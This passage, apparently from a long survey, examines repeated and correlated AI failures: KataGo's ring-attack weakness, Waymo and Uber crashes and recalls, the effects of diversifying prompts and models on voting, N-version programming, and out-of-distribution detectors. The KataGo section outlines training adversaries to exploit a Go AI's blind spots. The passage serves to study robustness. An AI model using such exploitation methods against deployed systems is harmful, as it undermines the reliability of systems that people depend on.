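More search helped in many positions. In eight of ten positions that KataGo had misplayed with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move with 500,000. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion.

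### Training against the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against that network, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring attack.

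In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks and two other defences. The first was nine rounds of training KataGo to resist an adversary, then training the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. For the second, they built a new Go program on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. KataGo instead uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points. The table shows how often an adversary trained against each version beat it with a ring attack.

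| Version | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

A different adversary attacked each version, so the higher rates for May 2024 aren't evidence that the defence got worse. Training the adversary that beat the May 2024 network took about 9% of the computation used to train that network.

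More search helps much more against some attacks than others, even on the same network. Another adversary beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in only 4% at 4,096.

The inference that the ring positions were out of distribution is well supported, although Wang and colleagues did not establish it directly. They rely on a suggestion from KataGo's creator, David Wu, that such groups are normally very rare, not on a count of training games. Adding a few ring positions to training stopped the original attack, much as a few new examples repaired the letter-puzzle models. The transformer also lost, which suggests that the convolutional design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because an opponent identical to KataGo may never explore these positions.

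The win rates do not measure how well KataGo would play in unfamiliar positions that arise by chance. The adversary trained to find positions that KataGo misjudges, and its later training favoured those where search also fails to correct the misjudgement. A chance position could be just as rare and still be easy to play. Adversarial inputs were also an exception to the default answers that Kang and colleagues found in image classifiers.

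The weakness also appears in other Go programs. Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which the best human players almost never beat. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot on a public server. Switching to another model therefore might not have removed the error.

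### Two cars and one towed truck

On 11 December 2023, two of Waymo's driverless taxis met the same odd input by chance in Phoenix. A tow truck was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and sat at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. The first taxi came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later the second taxi hit the pickup too. Both collisions were at low relative speed, neither taxi had a passenger, and no one was injured.

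Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes both collisions to a wrong prediction of how the towed pickup would move, caused by the persistent mismatch between its orientation and the tow truck's. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with the US road safety regulator, describes the same defect in all 444 vehicles with the affected software. Waymo updated them between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024.

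The second car is like a repeated sample from the model, except that it approached at a different time and received different sensor readings. If anything, those differences gave it a better chance of avoiding the mistake than resampling on an identical input would have.

Two collisions are weak evidence about the success rate. A system that handled this truck correctly 78% of the time would fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. It is also unclear from the filing whether other Waymo cars passed the truck safely. The filing does establish that two cars with the same defect failed in the same way, which is consistent with a concentrated error.

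The filing does not establish that the truck was unlike Waymo's training data. Waymo calls the configuration "exceptionally rare", meaning that cars seldom meet it on the road. The filing does not describe the training data, and it lists the cause as "NR", for "not reported". If Waymo trained its prediction system mostly on recorded traffic, such a truck would probably have been rare in the training data too. But simulated examples could have covered it, and a fault elsewhere in the software could have caused the same wrong prediction.

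### A label that kept changing

The Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, involved a scattered error. On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the report on the crash by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States.

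The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The system labelled her a vehicle, then "other", then a vehicle again, "other" again, a bicycle and "other" once more, according to investigation documents quoted in *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Couldn’t Detect People Outside of Crosswalks* (Fink, 2019). These successive classifications are the repeated draws in this case, although they were not random draws on a fixed input. The car's view of her kept changing as it approached, which may account for some of the disagreement.

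Scattered errors are a useful warning only if the system acts on the disagreement. *Blind Spot*, an article on the investigation, explains that Uber's software instead reset its tracking with each new label, losing the earlier movements that would have shown Herzberg heading into the car's path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that the system identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to brake safely. The safety driver was watching a video and did not see her in time, according to Fortune (2019).

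Investigators found that the software's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (quoted in Streetsblog, 2019). This gap resembles the image classifier's lack of a label for an aeroplane. However, the finding doesn't show what the training data contained, and people often cross roads away from crosswalks. Calling Herzberg's crossing out of distribution is therefore an inference, and a weaker one than for the towed truck.

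A car can also detect an unusual hazard and still respond badly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that detected potentially impassable flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit in April 2026. The car slowed down but drove into the flooded section.

### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

In a more recent case, the failure repeated many more times. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. The Washington Times (2026) reports that seven Waymo cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles.

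As with the towed truck, the repeated draws are separate encounters by cars with the same type of driving system. The record shows that the failure recurred, but it gives two possible reasons. The cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or they may have wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Neither reason shows that the closures were unlike the training data, and freeway construction is common.

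Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). The problem recurred, and in November California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after three of them had separately driven into construction zones near Burlingame, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Days later, Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles over closed freeway lanes, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

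The return of the problem looks like what happened with KataGo, which was still vulnerable to other versions of the attack after being trained against one. But the published accounts don't establish that the same error caused the incidents before and after the June update.

Recall records also omit the closures that cars handled correctly. Five entries in one day could be five failures in five encounters or five in several hundred. The records therefore show that cars with the same software can fail in the same way, but not how often they do.

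### School buses: a shared failure on a familiar input

Waymo's cars have also failed repeatedly on an input that was clearly not new to them. In the autumn of 2025, some cars stopped or slowed for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the bus turned off the lights or retracted its stop arm. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a 20 August software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software could wrongly classify a car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and move it out of the way.

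Waymo states that the behavior appeared only with this release, although the feature for making way for such vehicles was older. School buses had not become less familiar, so the software change explains the behavior much better than a gap in the training data does. All 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect, and Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to it but no collisions.

Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025. A year later, the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, noting that most of the reported incidents happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. That alone doesn't show that the fix failed, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and almost a year of driving followed it.

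## Trials of ways to make attempts differ

All of Waymo's recalled cars had the same defect, so sending another car past the school bus would have tested the same defect again. When a language model keeps failing, a user can change more than the random seed between attempts. They can change the temperature, rewrite the instructions, switch to a different model, or supply facts that the model did not have.

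Under fixed conditions, a vote over many attempts settles on the modal answer. Suppose the attempts instead come in equal shares from m set-ups, such as different prompts or models, and set-up j gives answer a with probability pⱼ(a). The vote then settles on the answer with the highest average probability,

(1/m) Σ pⱼ(a), summed over the m set-ups.

Making attempts differ therefore corrects a failing vote only if it makes the correct answer the most likely one. Retrying with a good checker requires a much smaller change, because it is enough for one set-up to have a usable success rate.

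### Temperature

Changing the temperature preserves the ranking of the possible next tokens, but it can change the most common answer, because several lines of reasoning may lead to the same answer. Suppose a solution can start in four ways. One has a probability of 40% and always leads to the same wrong answer, while the other three have 20% each and all lead to the correct one. At a temperature of 1, the correct answer is the most common, with a probability of 60%. At 0.5, the probability of the wrong start rises to 57%, so the wrong answer becomes the most common.

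*On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compares 1,024 attempts per question at two temperatures. Some hard questions had a few correct attempts at one temperature and none at the other, and some had none at either. Part of the difference could be luck, since any two batches of attempts can vary. But the paper also reports that going from 1,024 to 13,312 attempts solved no more problems, which suggests that the temperature itself mattered for some questions.

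### Different strategies for different attempts

*Model Capability Dominates* reports a test of varied prompts under majority voting in AIMO 3, a competition in which AI systems have five hours to answer 50 olympiad-level problems on one graphics processor. Nitarach used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and took a vote among eight attempts per problem at a temperature of 1. With the same prompt for every attempt, 21 runs averaged 39.3 correct answers.

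Nitarach then gave some of the eight attempts other instructions, such as trying small cases first or working backwards from the goal. Two mixtures of instructions scored 40, and the most even mixture scored 38. Changing the model had a much larger effect. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, also with eight attempts, averaged 31.0 over three runs.

Nitarach gives two reasons why the mixtures didn't help. At a temperature of 1, the attempts already follow different paths, so new instructions add little variety. Most of the other strategies were also weaker than the original prompt, so using them lowered the accuracy of individual attempts. Nitarach tested the first reason by lowering the temperature to 0.5, where extra variety should be most useful. At that temperature, the even mixture scored 36 and the original prompt alone scored 38.

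These differences are too small to support firm conclusions. The 21 baseline runs scored between 34 and 42, with a standard deviation of 1.7, and each mixture had only one run. A code-first strategy scored 41 on its first run, then 38 and 34. Detecting a true difference of one problem would take roughly 45 runs of each version. The results make a large gain from mixed prompts unlikely but can't rule out a small one. They also don't support the paper's conclusion that more variety steadily lowers the score.

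The paper also estimates the correlation between attempts on each problem and finds it negative, which it takes to mean that variety has nothing left to remove. The estimate could not have come out any other way. With v correct attempts out of N, and p̂ = v/N, it is

ρ̂ = [v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − p̂²] / [p̂(1 − p̂)] = −1/(N − 1).

The number of correct attempts cancels out. Eight attempts always give −0.14 and sixteen always give −0.07, whatever the model does.

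The trial also selected answers only by voting. According to the competition's hosts, gpt-oss-120b solves about 45.5 of the 50 problems at least once in 20 attempts, and about 49 in 100 attempts. The best score from voting was 42. Nitarach attributes the gap to correct answers that lost the vote, but some of it may exist only because 20 attempts solve more problems than eight. A good checker could still have recovered some of the problems lost in the vote, and varied prompts might have helped it.

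### Where varied prompts helped

Varying the prompt did better in trials that measured coverage. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for ideas on how to solve each problem, then put different ideas into the prompts for different attempts. The table shows the share of problems that GPT-4o mini solved at least once in 100 attempts.

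| Test | Same prompt | Its own ideas | Ideas from GPT-3.5 Turbo | Ideas from four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 78.5% | 83.5% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| MATH | 73.0% | 76.0% | 74.0% | 79.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 90.9% | 93.3% | 92.1% | 95.1% |

The MMLU-Pro result is the largest but the least convincing, because the questions typically have ten options. A hundred random guesses would almost always include the right one, so anything that makes the answers more varied raises coverage. On HumanEval, where random guessing doesn't help, the ideas from four models raised the number of solved tasks from 149 to 156 out of 164.

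The content of the added text matters. Wang and colleagues compared five kinds of addition. Ideas about the problem worked best, while ideas about baking and word-for-word repetition of the question brought no improvement. Similarly, in the trial by Labiad and colleagues, hints for the right problem helped far more than hints for a different one.

Planned search gave a larger gain. In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024), the model writes varied observations about a programming problem, combines them into plans, and then writes code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 41.4% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of competition tasks, in one attempt. With 200 ordinary attempts per problem, it solved 60.6% at least once, and with 200 planned attempts it solved 77.0%.

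Variety that comes only from randomness can also lower quality. *Grounding by Trying* (2024) examines models that write search queries. Raising the temperature made the queries more varied, but changing the worked examples in the prompt gave similar variety and better queries.

The results on voting and coverage are compatible. Wang and colleagues found that varying the prompts did not consistently improve majority voting on MATH. A hypothetical example shows how varying the prompts can help one measure and hurt the other. Suppose prompt A suits half of the problems and prompt B suits the other half. With a suitable prompt, the model answers correctly 50% of the time, and its errors are scattered. With an unsuitable prompt, it never answers correctly and gives the same wrong answer to a problem 60% of the time.

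With prompt A alone, both coverage and voting accuracy level off at 50%. With five attempts from each prompt, coverage rises to 97%. But on every problem, the correct answer has an average probability of 25% and one wrong answer has 30%, so a vote over many mixed attempts gets every problem wrong.

### Twenty-seven separately written programs

A larger change is to use a different system for each attempt. The classic test is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Programs that passed 200 random test cases then ran on a million more, and Knight and Leveson checked every output against that of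 a separately tested reference program.

Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. Yet at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of them. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 tests.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Others missed one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, and the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

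Knight and Leveson believe that the specification was clear. They suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that testing removes the unusual faults first, so the common ones are more likely to survive. They also caution that the programs were small, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and that the result does not make the method useless.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI coding agents write programs from the 1986 specification, using 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those never failed in the million main tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

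Programs written in different languages often failed the same tests. Of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same tests. The main cause was a geometrical shortcut: the task needed the smallest circle containing three points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the triangle has an obtuse angle.

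A majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. One program failed 10,469 times, which was more than half of all the single-program failures. Without it, the single-program average is 173, so the gain from voting was smaller than it first appears.

The average of 131 fits a simple explanation. Suppose 18 of the 48 programs make the same mistake and fail on the same 419 tests. A random trio then includes at least two of them 31% of the time, and 31% of 419 is about 131. If this is right, the other 30 programs handle those tests correctly, and a vote among all 48 would find the correct output, which a vote of three is too small to find reliably.

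Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared changes of different sizes in one experiment. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 contest problems in five programming languages with three styles of prompt. Nogueira and colleagues then simulated votes among five programs and measured what share of the improvement expected from independent failures each vote achieved:

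| What the five programs had in common | All five the same | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt style | 42% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Model | 24% | 44% |

Switching models made the most difference, and switching prompt styles made almost none. The prompts gave general instructions, such as to reason step by step or be unconventional, and contained no ideas about the particular problem. Programs failed together even more often on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary tests. Part of this overlap may come from differences in difficulty, because the calculation assumes that all tests of a given kind are equally hard. Edge cases are unusual inputs for a program, but they aren't necessarily unfamiliar to the model that wrote it.

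### Votes among different language models

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The multiple-choice format probably raises this figure. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models guessing at random among three wrong options would average 67%.

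A vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions. The models averaged 74.6%, and the vote beat 11 of them, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, which is true for a user who already knows which model is best. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so the vote failed to select an available correct answer on about 14% of all questions.

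Weak members can lower a vote's accuracy even when their errors differ. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, formed every trio from 15 models. On average, the vote scored 10 percentage points below the trio's best member on a hard set of questions and 2 points below on an easier one.

Mixing models helped when they were about equally accurate. Chen compared three samples from one strong model with one sample from each of three models. The correlation between errors was 0.80 for the single model and 0.42 for the mixed group, and the mixed group scored 2.7 percentage points higher on average. The advantage varied from 1 to 5 points depending on how Chen divided the samples. On MATH-500 it was 2 points, which could have been due to chance.

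Lower correlation brings so little because accuracy also determines how often two models fail together. Gorbett and colleagues write the probability that both accept the same false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each accepts a false claim and ρ is the correlation between their errors. They trained probes on the models' internal signals to judge claims, and found that pairing models from different families lowered the average ρ from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model accepts 15% of false claims, this reduces shared acceptance from 6.8% to 5.6%. Halving both error rates while ρ stays at 0.36 reduces it to about 3.1%. In the measured pairs, shared acceptance fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

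### Choosing models because they differ

A model's family is a crude guide to how it will fail. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, instead compared 38 models by how well their replies compress together. For two replies x and y to the same prompt, the distance is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)),

where C is the length after compression and xy is the two replies joined end to end. If the replies share a lot of structure, the joined text compresses to little more than one of them alone, and the distance is small. Tieman and Markou then shuffled the characters within each reply and removed the part of the distance that the shuffled text could predict. The remainder reflects how the models order their text, separately from length or the mix of characters.

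They calculated this score from 100 open-ended chat prompts and used it to predict errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. On all ten, pairs whose replies differed more gave the same wrong answer less often, after adjusting for accuracy and for similarity in meaning. The average rank correlation was a modest −0.22.

Tieman and Markou also ranked all 501,942 possible groups of five models by diversity and took the top 200. Majority votes in these groups gave an average of 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions across the ten benchmarks, compared with 12.7 in random groups of similar accuracy. The diverse groups gave 72.4 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 71.6, so about a third of the reduction in errors came from having more questions with no majority. Requiring four of the five models to agree removed the advantage, because the diverse groups then answered fewer questions than the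 random groups and were right about as often when they did answer.

This is better evidence for diversity than a comparison of unequal models, since the selected groups started with no advantage in accuracy. Selecting them also required no benchmark answers. But the benefit was about one fewer wrong answer per hundred questions, and the benchmarks do not separate familiar from unfamiliar material.

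### Questions that every model fails

No method that picks one of the models' answers can succeed on a question that all of them get wrong. Chen measured how common such questions are:

| Test | Models | Questions that all models failed |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 (5.2%) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 (7.9%) |
| GPQA Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 |
| GPQA Diamond, free response | not the full pool | 10 of 79 (12.7%) |

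The two GPQA rows differ because of the format, which Chen confirmed by comparing the same 79 questions in both formats. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, they would all miss a given question only about once in three million times, so a score of zero doesn't show that any of them knew the answer. The 12.7% may include some disputed failures, because removing the options can make a question vaguer and because language models graded the free responses.

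The figure for MATH-500 may also be too high. Chen's best model scored 83.6% there, while Qwen3-8B reached 94.8% with reasoning in Althoubi's study. Chen acknowledges that the automatic grading can miss answers in wordy replies, and a few misses would matter when the total is only 17.

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the first two fail independently. If the third is wrong on exactly the questions that only one of the first two misses, the three never all miss the same question. If it is instead wrong on exactly the other questions, all three miss the same quarter of the questions. Every pair is uncorrelated in both cases. Finding the limit for a group of models therefore requires counting the questions that all of them miss.

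### Adding information

Retrieval, tools and human answers can change an attempt more fundamentally, because they can supply information that more sampling would not. Two of the ten hardest questions on Colombian law asked about Resolution 368 of 2014, which the prompt did not include. Another depended on a 2024 court ruling that Manrique and colleagues say came after the models' training data. These are among the clearest cases of missing information in the trials, and a model without the document or ruling can do little more than guess.

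Manrique and colleagues recommend retrieval, but they tested every model without internet access, so their study doesn't measure how much retrieval helps. It would not have fixed all the shared failures. All the models missed the same five questions, and only one of these required a document they didn't have. In two others the correct option was "both" or "none", one was ambiguous, and one concerned a disputed legal doctrine. A person could explain what the ambiguous question was meant to ask, which a search could not do.

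Retrieved text can also be used to check answers. Only about half of the legal sources that the models cited in written answers were correct, and some did not exist. Looking up a citation would expose an invented source even if every attempt repeated it.

Access to documents does not guarantee a correct answer. Manrique and colleagues cite earlier tests of commercial legal research tools in the United States. The tools retrieved sources but still answered incorrectly 17% to 33% of the time. Those tests did not isolate questions unfamiliar to the underlying models. The AIMO 3 attempts could all run Python code, but the competition report does not compare them with attempts that could not, so it does not measure the tool's effect.

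The hints in Labiad and colleagues' trial roughly doubled the share of problems solved, which is closer to a measurement. But the hints often pointed to methods the model already had, and nobody checked whether the problems were unlike its training data. A direct test would use questions that depend on a document written after training, and compare the model's answers with the document, without it, and with an irrelevant document of the same length.

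Giving every attempt the same added information can create a new shared error. Suppose a search finds the right document 80% of the time. An attempt is correct 90% of the time with the document and 2% of the time without it, and the attempts that fail without it usually give the same wrong answer. If ten attempts share one search, a vote is right on about 80% of questions. If each attempt runs its own search and the searches fail independently, about 72% of the attempts on every question are correct, and the vote is nearly always right. But if the collection doesn't contain the document, all ten searches will fail.

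### Which changes move the modal answer

A new random seed only draws another sample from the same distribution. General instructions seem to do little more than that in the programming trial, where changing the prompt style hardly changed which tests the programs failed. Changing the temperature can change the most common answer, but only by shifting probability between answers the model can already produce. Adding problem-specific ideas, using another model or supplying a missing document can change the most common answer more, because each changes the available information or the method used.

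Most of these trials report coverage or voting accuracy, neither of which directly measures whether the most common answer changed. Coverage can rise because a rare correct answer became slightly less rare, and a vote among several models can improve because the others outvote one bad model. Researchers could measure the change directly by drawing perhaps fifty attempts at each question under each condition and comparing the most common answers. For a user without a checker, the useful figure is how often the most common answer goes from wrong to correct, minus how often the reverse happens.

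## Detection studies: recognising an unfamiliar input

Using another model, finding a document or asking a person usually takes more time or money than drawing another sample, so a user would want to do it only for the inputs that need it. Researchers build detectors to find these inputs. A detector scores each input or answer and flags it when the score crosses a threshold. Some detectors are designed to recognise inputs from outside the training distribution, and others to predict wrong answers. These targets overlap only partly, because a model can answer an unfamiliar input correctly and get a familiar one wrong.

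### Chance, ambiguity and missing knowledge

Statisticians call uncertainty from chance or ambiguity aleatoric, and uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic. Nobody can predict how a fair coin will land, however much they know about the coin, so that uncertainty is aleatoric. Uncertainty about whether a coin is fair is epistemic, and a few hundred tosses would largely remove it. The question "Who won the cup?" is ambiguous until someone says which cup, and more training data would not change that. A person's birthday has one right answer, so a model that is unsure of it lacks knowledge that more training data could supply.

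With several networks that all fit the same training data, one can separate the two kinds. If network i gives the possible labels probabilities pᵢ, and p̄ is the average over m networks, then

H(p̄) = (1/m) Σ H(pᵢ) + I,

where H is entropy, the same measure of spread that semantic entropy uses. The average entropy of the networks is the aleatoric part, and the remainder I is the epistemic part. Suppose two networks each give a picture a 50% chance of being a cat and 50% of being a dog. The total is 0.69, all of it aleatoric. If one network is certain of "cat" and the other of "dog", the total is still 0.69, but all of it is epistemic.

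Sampling one model repeatedly cannot reveal that an input is unfamiliar, because a network that is certain of "cat" gives that answer every time. Semantic entropy misses repeated errors for the same reason. Varied answers don't settle the matter either, since they may mean that the model lacks a fact or that the question has many answers.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore compared answers from different models. They used a similarity score that is 1 when two answers mean the same thing, and calculated

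- AU = 1 − the average similarity between answers from one model,
- TU = 1 − the average similarity between that model's answers and other models' answers,
- EU = TU − AU.

AU stands for aleatoric uncertainty, EU for epistemic uncertainty and TU for total uncertainty. If a model always answers "1912" and that answer's average similarity to the other models' answers is 0.3, AU is 0 and EU is 0.7.

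The experiments used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer. Two answers from each of the five models predicted errors better on average than ten answers from one model. The largest gain in AUROC, 0.15, was on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. Among the 5% of answers where a model's samples agreed most, epistemic uncertainty (EU) was still higher for wrong answers than for right ones. On the short factual questions of SimpleQA, using total uncertainty (TU) raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is not much better than chance.

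The method works best when a question has one right answer. Several good summaries of the same article can differ a lot, so disagreement between them is weak evidence of an error. The method can also fail if the models have similar training data and make the same mistakes, as they often did on Colombian law.

*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) cautions against reading patterns of error as missing knowledge. A model's knowledge is the same on every run through a set of questions. If several questions need the same missing fact, the model should get them all wrong together, but the missing fact can't explain why two questions come out right on the same runs and wrong on others. Something else that the questions share within a run, such as a random seed, must produce that pattern.

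### Four detectors and what they need

Most detectors were first developed for image classifiers. The simplest uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the most likely label:

MSP(x) = max over c of p(c | x).

A low value raises an alarm. The energy score uses the raw scores z that the network produces before it converts them into probabilities:

E(x) = −ln Σ exp(z_c), summed over the labels c.

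A high energy value flags an input as unfamiliar. Suppose one picture gets raw scores of 8 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", and another gets 2 and −4. "Cat" leads by six in both cases, so the maximum softmax probability is 99.8% for both pictures. The energy is about −8 for the first picture and −2 for the second, so only energy distinguishes a clear cat from a picture that scores poorly on both labels.

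Mahalanobis distance uses the network's internal features, usually the list of numbers e(x) just before the final layer. An engineer calculates the average features μ_c of each class in the training data, and a matrix Σ that records how much the features normally vary. The score is

d(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the features normally vary little. If the features have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a point two units from the average scores 1 if it lies in the first direction and 16 if it lies in the second.

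The fourth detector is a generative model, which assigns a probability p(x) to the input itself. A language model already does this for text, because multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole prompt. The detector flags an input as unfamiliar when p(x) is unusually low.

| Detector | What the user needs |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | The probability of each label |
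| Energy | The raw score of each label |
| Mahalanobis distance | The internal features, and statistics from the training data |
| Likelihood | A generative model and its probability for the input |
| Disagreement between answers | Only the answers |

Yang and colleagues note that token probabilities are often unavailable to people who use a closed model through an API, an interface for outside software. These users may have only the model's answers to compare.

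### Do these detectors measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues argue that two methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution. Mahalanobis distance measures whether the network's features for the input are unusual, and maximum softmax probability measures whether the label is uncertain. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns features that separate the two, but training doesn't require it to learn what separates both from everything else.

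In their clearest experiment, Li and colleagues trained a small image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

Another experiment used larger networks trained on ImageNet to test how much of the problem a better formula could solve. A linear classifier was trained on the features of both familiar and OOD images, which a real detector would not have. It still could not fully separate the two sets. Even with the largest network, pretrained on internet-scale data, any detector that uses those features would fall short of the maximum AUROC by more than 5%.

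Other errors arose because Mahalanobis distance includes many features irrelevant to the shift. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the directions that worked best for one set of OOD images made detection worse on others, so to choose them an engineer would need to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar image to expect.

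Detectors based on label uncertainty mistook some familiar images for out-of-distribution (OOD) ones and missed many OOD images. Many ImageNet photos show several objects, so the network is uncertain about the label even though the photo is familiar. The detectors separated such photos from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures, which belonged to none of the network's classes, produced no more uncertainty than familiar images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detectors missed over 60% of OOD images on average across 14 networks.

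The detectors did worse on text. Li and colleagues used a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With the same kind of threshold, the detectors missed more than 92% of the examples from each of two other collections. One of these, SNLI, uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have classified many SNLI examples correctly.

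A low p(x) under a generative model isn't enough to show that an input is unfamiliar, even though such a model seems better suited to the task. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the input came from elsewhere depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), which p(x) alone does not determine. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar values drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones from a curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values assigns the same low p(x) to −2 and 2. But 2 is about seven times as probable under the unfamiliar curve as under the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times as probable under the familiar curve.

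A model that describes the data better can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In this example, the perfect model's likelihood gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model centred far to the left describes the familiar values very badly, but its likelihood gives an AUROC of about 0.92 because it ranks larger values as less likely, which is the best possible order here.

Yang and colleagues describe a method for text that comes closer to the ratio by comparing a finetuned model with its pretrained original. If the original assigns a text a higher probability than the finetuned model does, the text is probably unlike the finetuning data. This method only detects text that is unfamiliar relative to the finetuning data. Detecting text unlike the pretraining data in the same way would require a model of the text that pretraining left out.

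Li and colleagues also tested several proposed repairs:

- **Training on outliers.** They trained a network to be uncertain about a set of unrelated images. Detection usually improved, but accuracy on shifted versions of ordinary images fell by over 10%.
- **An extra class for everything else.** They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as belonging to that class, but not hamsters and mice.
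- **Epistemic uncertainty.** This shrinks as training data accumulates, because fewer networks still fit the data. With unlimited data from the training distribution it would disappear, although OOD inputs would still exist. In their test, detection got worse as the network received more training data.

### Predicting failure instead of origin

A detector can be useful without identifying where an input came from, as long as it predicts when the model will fail. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* supports this by simulating a detector that knows the origin of every image, using 27 sets of out-of-distribution images and two networks. Even with images of entirely new classes, this detector usually missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images.

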